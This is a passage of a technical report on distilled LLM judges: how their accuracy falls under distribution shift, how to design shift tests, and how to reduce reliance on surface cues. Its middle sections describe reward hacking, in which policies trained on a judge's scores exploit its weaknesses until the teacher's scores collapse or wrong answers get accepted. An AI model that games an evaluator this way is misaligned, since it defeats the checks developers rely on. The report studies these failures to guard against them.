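A judge can lose accuracy on new answers simply because they are harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 general models check solutions written by the same 15 models. Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch, while their correct answers were only slightly easier to recognise. None of the 15 was a specialised judge, so a shortcut learned in judge training can't explain the result.

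The untrained models in the table control for difficulty. On average, the trained judges scored 3.6 points lower on new answers than on old ones, and the untrained models scored 3.5 points lower, so difficulty alone could explain the average drop. Five of the nine judges dropped more than the model they were built from and four dropped less, but none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce with 2,500 pairs.

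The control is imperfect because the untrained models' accuracy had less room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B started at 30.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A good judge might lose more accuracy than these models did on equally difficult items, which further weakens the case for a shortcut.

Comparing judges on the same items avoids the problem, since the items are equally hard for both. The judges adapted to the kind of answer they trained on. Training on new answers instead of old ones raised accuracy on new answers by an average of 4.1 points and lowered it on old answers by 1.1. In all nine cases, it helped more on new answers than on old ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on new answers were also more accurate on new answers than on old ones, whereas all three untrained models were less accurate on new answers.

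That adaptation may be legitimate. A judge could learn which mistakes newer models tend to make, which would help less on older models' answers but wouldn't be a shortcut. Both answers in a pair come from one model, so some of the easiest style cues were unavailable. A distilled judge trained on pairs that mix answers from different models, as in *JudgeLM*, has more opportunity to learn such cues and could lose more accuracy when new models arrive.

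The results for unseen questions are clearer. The trained judges lost an average of 4.9 points on unseen questions, counting both those trained on old answers and those trained on new ones. The largest loss was 10.2 points. Difficulty can't explain this, because the untrained models did almost equally well on both sets of questions, with an average difference of 0.3 points.

A likely explanation is that the judge remembers answers. Each problem has one correct final answer, so a judge that has seen several pairs about a problem can look for that answer in new solutions without checking the working. Singh and colleagues didn't test this directly. But a developer who splits the data by pair, letting the same question appear in both training and test sets, will overestimate how well the student judges new questions.

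An evaluator can stay reliable when it judges a new model's answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers adjusted an evaluator's probabilities to match how often answers from four models were correct, then froze the evaluator and used it to train a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. On 25,600 of that model's answers, the probabilities still tracked the true accuracy, though they were slightly too cautious. However, training a model against a student can cause a more difficult shift, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily lead to better results in such training.

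### Other formats and subjects

Early distilled judges did well on their own tests and badly on each other's. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. In the table below, the first two result columns show the percentage of correct comparisons, and the last shows the correlation with the reference scores.

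| Judge | JudgeLM's test (%) | PandaLM's test (%) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at giving scores, but it did worse than a coin flip at comparing two answers, partly because it couldn't handle the unfamiliar task. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it reached 54.2% on JudgeLM's test, about halfway from its original result to GPT-4's. A drop in performance after a change of format can therefore mean that the student no longer follows new instructions, regardless of what it has learned about quality.

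Other results support the same conclusion. When asked to explain before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their original output format. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt cut its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. When Auto-J was asked about a specific quality, such as whether an answer contained invented claims, its accuracy was usually within about a point of its accuracy with general instructions. Safety was an exception, where specific instructions raised accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

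Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these judge models into classifiers for one task. They trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for Vicuna. On a measure of agreement that runs to 100, DeBERTa and two versions of Vicuna scored 83–85 with one another but only 64–65 with GPT-4. This fits the idea that all three learned the same simple rule. But they would also agree with one another if training had averaged out random mistakes in the labels, so the figures don't prove that the rule was a shortcut.

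Stronger evidence comes from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The four judges were right on only 17–47% of these pairs, depending on the judge and the part, and GPT-4 on 64–77%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a judge that scores well below that must have favored something about the worse answers. But GPT-4 is a much stronger model than the ones these judges were built from, and those base models may have had the same weakness before training.

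Some later developers dealt with the format problem by training on more than one format. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes judges trained on synthetic GPT-4 data to compare answers, rate single answers and write feedback. Of these, Auto-J held up best across the other judges' tests, which suggests that training on several formats helps. But Skywork-Critic (2024) only compares pairs and was trained with one fixed prompt.

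A change of subject is harder to fix with a new prompt format, because what makes an answer good changes too. A student trained on general chat may have learned that complete, well-organised answers tend to win, which doesn't help much in choosing between two equally tidy proofs. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Auto-J correctly identified invented claims in 63.1% of dialogues, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4. This again compares a small model with a large one, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the judge's training.

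### Reading a fall between two benchmarks

Skywork-Critic-70B seems to rely on a shortcut that fails on harder data. Qian and colleagues report that it was right on 90.45% of RewardBench but only 65.81% of JudgeBench. A judge might do well on RewardBench by preferring careful, polished answers.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* to make stylistic preferences useless. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one in much the same style. But questions that GPT-4o can't answer reliably are also difficult to judge, so moving from RewardBench to JudgeBench both removes style cues and makes the items harder.

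Comparison with a general model helps to separate these effects. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training as a judge, fell 21.4 points, from 84.46% to 63.06%, while Skywork-Critic fell 24.6 points. The 3.2-point difference could easily be chance, because this version of JudgeBench has only 620 pairs. Skywork-Critic lost 61% of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama lost 62%.

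The ideal control would be Llama-3.1-70B, the earlier version that Skywork-Critic was built from. Tan and colleagues tested both on JudgeBench and found that Skywork-Critic was about five points more accurate, at 57.4%. (Their figure for Skywork-Critic is lower because they used fewer pairs and tested each in both orders.) Training therefore still helped it on the harder items, which one would not expect if it had learned only surface cues.

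Skywork-Critic's advantage over Llama-3.3-70B varied by benchmark. It led by 6.0 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on JudgeBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, but trailed by 1.2 on PPE, a multilingual set of preferences. A developer who chose Skywork-Critic for its RewardBench score would have gained much less, or nothing, on the other benchmarks.

The teacher is the other useful control. *JudgePanel*'s panel fell from 94.54% on RewardBench to 46.28% on PPE, and its student fell from 91.33% to 45.61%. The student's fall of 45.7 points looks less serious beside the panel's, which was even larger. As before, these averages don't show how often the two agreed.

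### Designing a shift test

A developer has to plan a shift test before training, because the test data must be kept out of the training set. There is no standard procedure, and the sizes and limits below are judgment calls.

1. Hold out a random set of questions together with all their answers, every answer from one or two of the newest models, and one whole subject. If the student will have to grade in more than one format, set aside some familiar items for the panel to grade in the new format too.
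2. Build a familiar test set and one set for each change. Where possible, change only one thing at a time. For example, the set for newer models should use questions of the same kind and difficulty as the familiar set.
3. Check that each change weakens the suspected cues. If a restricted-input predictor that sees only length matches the panel's verdict on 80% of the familiar items and 80% of the new ones, the student could pass while relying entirely on length.
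4. Run the panel twice on every item. If its two verdicts agree less often on the new items, some of the student's fall comes from less stable panel verdicts.
5. Run the student's base model on the same items in the same format, and calculate

excess fall = (student's fall in agreement) − (base model's fall in agreement)

About 1,000 items per set is a reasonable size. Suppose the student's agreement with the panel falls from 90% on familiar items to 78% on answers from a new model, while the base model's falls from 76% to 70%. The excess fall is 6 points. If the four figures are treated as independent, its margin of error with 1,000 items per set is

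1.96 × √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 1,000) ≈ 5 points

With 200 items per set, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to detect this drop. Running the panel twice on five sets of 1,000 items (one familiar and four changed) takes 10,000 verdicts, which would cost about $620 at the price of Wang and colleagues' jury.

An excess fall shows that the student's training carried over poorly, but not why. The next step is to calculate the student's residual accuracy on the new set. If this is below 50% when measured against a length-only predictor, but the student does well on the other items, the student is probably following length or something correlated with it. If its errors are unrelated to any known cue, it may have lost a real skill or depend on a cue that nobody has identified.

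The developer should decide in advance which results will stop deployment. Deployment should stop if the student does no better on the new items than its untrained base model or a length-only predictor, since the training has then not helped where it is needed. It should also stop if the excess fall is clearly above zero and residual accuracy is below 50%. For a student that will rank models, a wrong ranking should be enough on its own. Suppose the panel prefers a new model's answers in 55% of comparisons and the student prefers them in 45%. If the difference is larger than the margin of error, the student would recommend the wrong model even if it agreed with the panel on most individual items.

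If accuracy falls equally for the student and its controls, the new items are probably just harder. The student may still be too inaccurate to judge them alone, but the developer could send the doubtful cases to the panel. Huang and colleagues did this with JudgeLM as the judge and GPT-4 in place of the panel. Their confidence measure compares the judge's uncertainty with its base model's to estimate whether an item resembles the judge's training data. Sending the half of the items with lower confidence scores to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%.

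The developer should repeat the test for newer models whenever the student starts judging answers from a new model. Each repeat requires 1,000 new items and two runs of the panel, and costs about $124. The old test set can't replace the new items because it contains no answers from the new model.

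## What happens when another model is trained on the student's scores

The answers in an ordinary shift test come from models that were not trained on the student's scores. When a developer instead uses the student as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model in training, known as the policy, mostly writes whatever the student rewards after hundreds of steps. If the student overrates some kind of answer, the policy is likely to find it eventually, even if such answers were too rare to affect the student's agreement with its teacher. This makes it harder for a student to stay accurate under this shift than under any other.

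*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem using a model that has three possible answers to a question. The evaluator scores each answer as 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
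| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest score. This hardly matters on ordinary data, because the third answer seldom comes up. If a developer draws two different answers at random, the evaluator gives the better one a higher score about 92% of the time.

If the developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average true quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four. With a hundred samples and the same evaluator, it falls to 0.47, because the third answer appears in 87% of such batches and always scores highest.

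Training a model on the student's scores can quickly increase the surface cues in its output. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on an imperfect reward began to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 points.

### The rise and fall of the teacher's score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so they used labels from an evaluator with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against the smaller evaluators. In this report's terms, the large evaluator was a single-model teacher and the smaller ones were label-only students.

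The students' scores kept rising, while the teacher's rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the teacher's score with two formulas, one for picking the best of n samples and one for reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b × d)

R = d(a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the student's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the teacher's score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger students had a smaller b, so a developer could optimize against them for longer. The first formula was based on data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when Gao and colleagues extended the experiment to 60,000.

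They explained the fall using answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the student may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then lengthens its answers past the point where it helps. They tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, but this worked much like stopping the training early. They cautioned that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator, and that the formulas might not hold for policies that were.

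More training data postpones the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter teacher and label-only students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the students on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question. The teacher's score at its peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This matches an upper limit that they derive for a simplified model:

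gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit grows slowly because comparisons can only identify the best of the answers they cover, and the best of many random draws improves very little as the number of draws increases. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 24%. A developer who plans to optimize hard against a label-only student therefore can't expect more panel verdicts to make it safe. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

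### Two students with similar agreement

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) extends Gao and colleagues' design to trace-trained students. It provides the most direct evidence on whether a student's agreement with its teacher predicts how well the student holds up when another model is trained on its scores. The teacher is a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length and then scores each answer from 0 to 9.

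The students were Qwen3 models, which learned from the teacher's scores on about 164,000 examples. The label-only students had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the trace-trained ones had 1.7 to 8 billion. The trace-trained students also had a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the teacher's score and ŝ is the student's. An error of three points costs 0.11, and an invalid score earns −1. This round mostly corrected formatting. It reduced the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

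Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 held-out examples with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For numerical scores, D_observed is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same answer, and D_expected is the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

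The label-only student, with 14 billion parameters, reached an agreement score of 87.8, up from 41.7 before training. The trace-trained student, with 4 billion parameters, reached 85.9. Anyone choosing between them by agreement would have picked the label-only student.

They then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the students' scores for up to 1,200 steps, using instructions the students hadn't seen. At intervals, the student and the teacher scored each policy's answers to held-out instructions.

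With the label-only students, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the student, while their scores from the teacher collapsed. This happened with every size of student and all three policies. Larger students allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. With the 14-billion-parameter student and the Llama policy, Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting point. The teacher's scores collapsed at all four, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

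With the trace-trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores rose on both scales. The teacher's scores increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter trace-trained student, the policies' scores peaked higher and then fell less than with the label-only student of the same size, but they still fell, so learning from traces was not enough for a very small student.

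The better-performing students also took a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the trace-trained student, because it had to reason about every answer the policy generated.

### Which part of the training mattered

Several variations help show why the trace-trained students held up better. The table gives each student's agreement with the teacher and how the teacher's scores for the resulting policies changed.

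| Student | Agreement | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, labels only | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, labels and the teacher's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, own reasoning, no teacher traces | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, own reasoning, no teacher traces | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, short traces (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell the most of the three trace lengths |
| 8B, medium traces (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than short, worse than long |
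| 8B, long traces (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, long traces | 85.9 | Rose |

The students trained without teacher traces learned to write their own reasoning through reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores. With 4 billion parameters, such a student agreed with the teacher almost as often as the trace-trained one (85.1 against 85.9), but the policies trained on its scores collapsed. Writing out reasoning before scoring is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. This comparison controls for whether the student writes before scoring, which *JudgePanel*'s comparison of training data does not, but the two students may still have differed in how much they wrote.

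The rubrics were checklists that the teacher wrote for each instruction. The student received them both during training and when scoring the policy. With them, it had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained on its scores still collapsed. One possible reason is that a checklist specifies what to look for, but a label-only student still has to do all the checking in a single pass.

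Liu and colleagues varied the trace length by setting the teacher to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Of the shorter traces, they kept only those that led to the same score as high effort. Longer traces gave better policies but also higher agreement, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of trace length from that of agreement.

Three students in the table had an agreement of about 86 on familiar answers, so that measure couldn't have distinguished them, but training on their scores led to different results. The 4B student with long traces produced policies whose teacher scores rose, the 8B student with medium traces had mixed results, and the 8B student with no traces produced a collapse.

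Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in a smaller experiment with students that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The label-only student matched the teacher's choice 90.0% of the time, and the trace-trained student matched it 94.8% of the time. The trace-trained student was also clearly more accurate here, so this result is weaker evidence about the limits of agreement. Comparing answers also made policy training take about six times as long.

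### The teacher's judgment or its flaws?

Inspection showed that the policies got high scores by producing outputs that exploited weaknesses in the teacher itself, so a rising teacher score did not prove that the answers were improving.

Another judge, GPT-4.1, also overrated the Llama policy trained with the 4B student. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%.

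The result is still strong evidence that the larger trace-trained students copied their teacher closely. Each policy learned only from a student's scores, so the outputs it found were ones that the student overrated. With the larger trace-trained students, the teacher overrated these outputs too, although they were unlike ordinary answers. With the label-only students, it didn't. This is a much more demanding test of imitation than agreement on 738 familiar examples, but it also showed that both the larger trace-trained students and the teacher failed to recognise whether an answer was good.

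It is less clear whether the student learned the weakness from the teacher. GPT-4.1 had a similar weakness although it was not trained as a student in this experiment, so Qwen3 might have had it before distillation. However, Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the scores of the original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned but had no training as a judge. These policies soon received high scores from Qwen3-4B but showed only limited improvement when the teacher scored them.

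Distillation therefore made a difference, but it's unclear how. It may have passed the teacher's weakness on to the student, or it may have removed weaknesses of Qwen3's own that were easier to exploit, leaving the policies to find one that Qwen3 already shared with the teacher. A simple follow-up would be to have the original Qwen3 and the students trained without teacher traces score the policies' final outputs. If they overrate these outputs as much as the trace-trained students do, the weakness was probably there before distillation.

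The slow early phase may be the best sign that the student learned some real judgment. Liu and colleagues think the later surge began when the policies found effective strategies for getting high scores. The earlier gains could reflect better answers, and human ratings of answers from around step 500 would show whether they do. The trace-trained students probably learned enough of the teacher's judgment to rule out some easy shortcuts, but they shared at least one of its serious flaws.

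The second outcome, in which the student and teacher share a weakness, is more dangerous for a developer than the first. If the shortcut is the student's alone, running the teacher on a sample of the policy's answers reveals the problem. If the teacher shares the weakness, that check falsely reassures the developer. A second model may not help either, especially if it comes from the same company, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 do, so a person has to read the answers.

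### Related experiments from 2026

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with a student distilled from a panel. The closest work uses judges that were not distilled from a panel.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using eight general models as judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance on held-out problems, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training. Accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average, and it often fell. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 68% to 100% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Some accepted mistakes were ordinary. One solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28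 and got 31.

To check that the training method could work, Wang also rewarded the policies for correct answers. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their scores. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

Better judges were fooled less. Wang measured this with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

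where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and F is the share it accepts later. A value of 0 means that nothing has changed, and 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy, h reached 0.98 with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 with 3 billion and 0.37 with 7 billion, all from the Qwen2.5 family. Across all 12 combinations, h had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training.

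The range of judges in each study may explain why this seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement is a poor guide. Wang's judges differed a lot in initial ability, while most of Liu and colleagues' students had agreement scores between 85 and 90. Ordinary accuracy can be enough to identify a bad judge but not to rank several good ones. Even in Wang's study, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were similarly good at the start, but their h values ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

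An evaluator can also be a poor training signal for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), untrained judges checked answers against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings matched the reference verdicts less often but led to slightly better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between answers to the same question, and true-or-false marks produce many ties. The result should be treated with some caution because the final grader was gpt-oss-120b, the model whose weaknesses Liu and colleagues' policies had exploited. It is still a reason to train a student on a panel's full range of scores where the panel provides them.

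*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closest to a multi-agent version, though it uses a debate directly as the reward during training, with no distilled student. The experimenters compared a judge that reads only one side's argument with judges that also read an opponent's reply, or a reply and a further response. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the extra turns helped more. The experimenters describe the evidence for a benefit from the extra turns as tentative.

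If the benefit is real, distillation may not preserve it. A live opponent can use the policy's own abilities to point out what is wrong with an answer, but a student that simulates a panel writes the objections itself, and its ability to do so stays fixed while the policy improves. A mixed panel might also be harder to exploit than gpt-oss-120b, since an output would have to mislead most of its members, but nobody has tested whether a student trained on the panel's judgments would be harder to exploit too.

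### Using optimization to look for shortcuts

The developer can also use optimization as a test before deployment, because it finds cues that nobody has specified. The developer can train a small policy on the student's scores, save ten copies during training, and have both the student and the panel score 200 held-out answers from each copy. The 2,000 panel verdicts would cost about $124 at the price of the jury in *Reasoning Jury*. People should rate a smaller sample from the same copies.

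If the panel's scores fall while the student's rise, the student has a shortcut that the panel lacks. Researchers can look for it in the answers on which the two differ most. If both sets of scores rise while the human ratings fall, the panel shares the student's weakness, and training the student to copy the panel more closely won't help.

The scores have to come from held-out questions and use the same sampling settings each time. In Wang's experiments, the accuracy of answers written during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four that Wang examined more closely, it rose mostly because the policy's random samples had become more like its single most likely answer, which had hardly improved.

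A cheaper version needs no training and costs about $25. The developer samples 64 answers to each of 200 questions and has the panel compare the answer the student scores highest with a randomly chosen one. The developer then repeats this with the student's highest-scoring answer among only the first eight, for a total of 400 verdicts. If the panel prefers the student's choice less often with 64 answers than with eight, the student is already selecting for something other than quality.

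Passing a test that only selects among the policy's samples is weak evidence of safety, because the selected samples stay close to what the policy already writes. A short training run can also miss problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores began to surge only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a test that stopped at step 500 would not have shown the surge.

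## Reducing the student's reliance on surface cues

A developer who finds that a student relies on a surface cue can change the student's training data or loss, have another model check its verdicts, or keep using the panel to judge some items. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on evaluators that learned from human preferences, and apparently never on a student distilled from a panel. Earlier sections covered other options, including training on traces, rewarding sound rationales and having an assistant model revise the teacher's feedback.

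### Changing the training data

Balancing the training data breaks the link between a cue and the verdict. In the invented set of 2,000 panel verdicts in which the longer answer wins 90% of the time, the developer could keep only 200 of the 1,800 pairs that the longer answer won. This leaves 400 pairs and discards 80% of the verdicts. Giving each pair that the shorter answer won nine times the weight keeps all the verdicts, but the set then carries only about as much information as

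(1,800 × 1 + 200 × 9)² / (1,800 × 1² + 200 × 9²) = 720

equally weighted pairs.

A training set in which longer answers win half the pairs can still teach the student to prefer them. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the pairs the student can't check and 50% of the pairs it can, which comes to 65% overall. If the developer randomly discards pairs that the longer answer won until they make up half the set, the longer answer still wins 68% of the pairs the student can't check. The student would therefore keep picking the longer answer in all of those pairs, though with less confidence.

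Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which cue and quality conflict, rather than removing pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner. The new pairs need no new verdicts, because adding a cue to a losing answer shouldn't make it win. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

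After this training, the evaluators disagreed with people on an average of 32.5% of matched pairs across the five cues, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The evaluators had originally preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the training corrected preferences that weren't excessive.

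This design is likely to cause overcorrection, because the cue appears only on the losing answer in the added pairs. A student can fit those pairs by penalizing the cue wherever it appears, which is another shortcut. Adding the cue to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would stop that shortcut from improving the fit. The panel should judge a sample of those pairs again, since padding an answer that won narrowly can make it the worse of the two.

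### Changing the loss

PRISM, which Ye and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps the original pairs and changes the loss. Its premise is that changes such as lengthening an answer or making its tone more flattering shouldn't affect its score. The developer has to name the cues first. In the experiments, a program measured length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rated other features, such as flattery, from 0 to 10. The loss is

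average of −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁K ) + λ₂R

with

K = Σ αⱼ exp( −(Φⱼ(y⁺) − Φⱼ(y⁻))² / ωⱼ² )

Φⱼ is the amount of cue j in an answer, the weights αⱼ add up to 1, and ωⱼ sets how big a difference in cue j counts as large. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting λ₁K therefore trains the student towards a slightly larger lead on pairs where the cues can't explain the verdict. R adds up the squared correlations between the student's scores and each cue within a batch of answers, which penalises scores that rise or fall with length.

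Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, so the K term can raise a pair's influence on training by only about a tenth, and R probably accounts for most of the effect.

PRISM's model with 8 billion parameters scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method and 84.7% for a standard evaluator built on the same base model by the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, the scores PRISM assigned to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while a standard evaluator's scores correlated strongly with length.

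An evaluator whose scores barely correlate with length across a whole dataset can still favor longer or shorter answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* retests an older method that adjusts the scores of already trained evaluators for length. On a set of general instructions, the method cut the average correlation between score and length across the whole set from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest of the five evaluators now tended to score longer answers lower. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the one the method was meant to remove.

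DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, checks directly whether the student's scores change when a cue does. Before training, its fixed editing rules produce plainer versions of each winning answer. The student then trains normally for the first 5% of steps. After that, it scores the plainer versions at every step, and DynaCF calculates

s = average change in the winner's lead + μ × share of versions that now lose

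w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed verdict. DynaCF multiplies the pair's ordinary loss by w. If a winning answer leads by 2.0, and two plainer versions lead by 1.8 and 1.2, the average change is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual.

This amounts to balancing the pairs in which the student is currently using the cue. In the worked example from earlier, the student can't check half of the pairs, and there it scores the longer answer 1.39 higher. Suppose DynaCF's only edit removes the winner's extra length. Pairs that the longer answer won then lose weight, while those that the shorter answer won keep theirs. The student settles at an advantage a for the longer answer where

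4(1 − a) = eᵃ

which gives a ≈ 0.56. The 4 comes from the longer answer winning four times as often as the shorter one.

The student's confidence in the longer answer falls from 80% to 64%, but it still picks that answer in every pair it can't check. The weights recover as the student relies less on length, so the method weakens the shortcut without removing it. This still helps because weak evidence of quality can now outweigh length, and the student is less likely to be confidently wrong.

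RM-Bench allows a more direct comparison of the two methods. In its easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer does. A large gap between an evaluator's scores on the easy and hard pairs suggests that it relies on style.

| Evaluator | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
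| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard loss | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard loss | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 |

PRISM scored below 50% on the hard pairs, so it chose the more elaborate wrong answer slightly more than half the time, possibly because formatting wasn't among the cues it measured. The other Llama evaluators in the table learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate PRISM's effect. Its overall score is also uncertain, because Ye and colleagues give an average of 71.0%, but their scores by difficulty average 71.3% and those by subject average 73.1%.

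The evidence for DynaCF is better, because each DynaCF model has a counterpart trained with the standard loss on the same HelpSteer3 human preferences. The gap narrowed for both model sizes, and scores on easy pairs hardly changed. A student that only paid less attention to style should have done worse on the easy pairs, so these students probably also became better at judging content. The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks, especially for the larger model, which gained 0.6 points on RewardBench and 0.1 on RewardBench 2.

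DynaCF has to measure sensitivity repeatedly during training, because a model that hasn't yet learned to judge has few shortcuts to detect. When Liu and colleagues measured it only once, before training, the smaller model's score on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below the 41.3% it reached with the standard loss. Training on the plainer versions as extra pairs gave 71.8–72.6% on RM-Bench overall, while using them only to set the weights gave 73.1%. DynaCF added 12–13% overhead to training, as measured by throughput.

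DynaCF's main weakness is that its rules don't distinguish unfair cues from useful ones. Removing the headings from a long set of instructions may make them harder to follow. The student should then give them a lower score, but DynaCF would still reduce the weight of the pair.

### Checking verdicts with a bias detector

If retraining the student isn't possible, another model can check its verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues built a reasoning-based bias detector that does this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025). It reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

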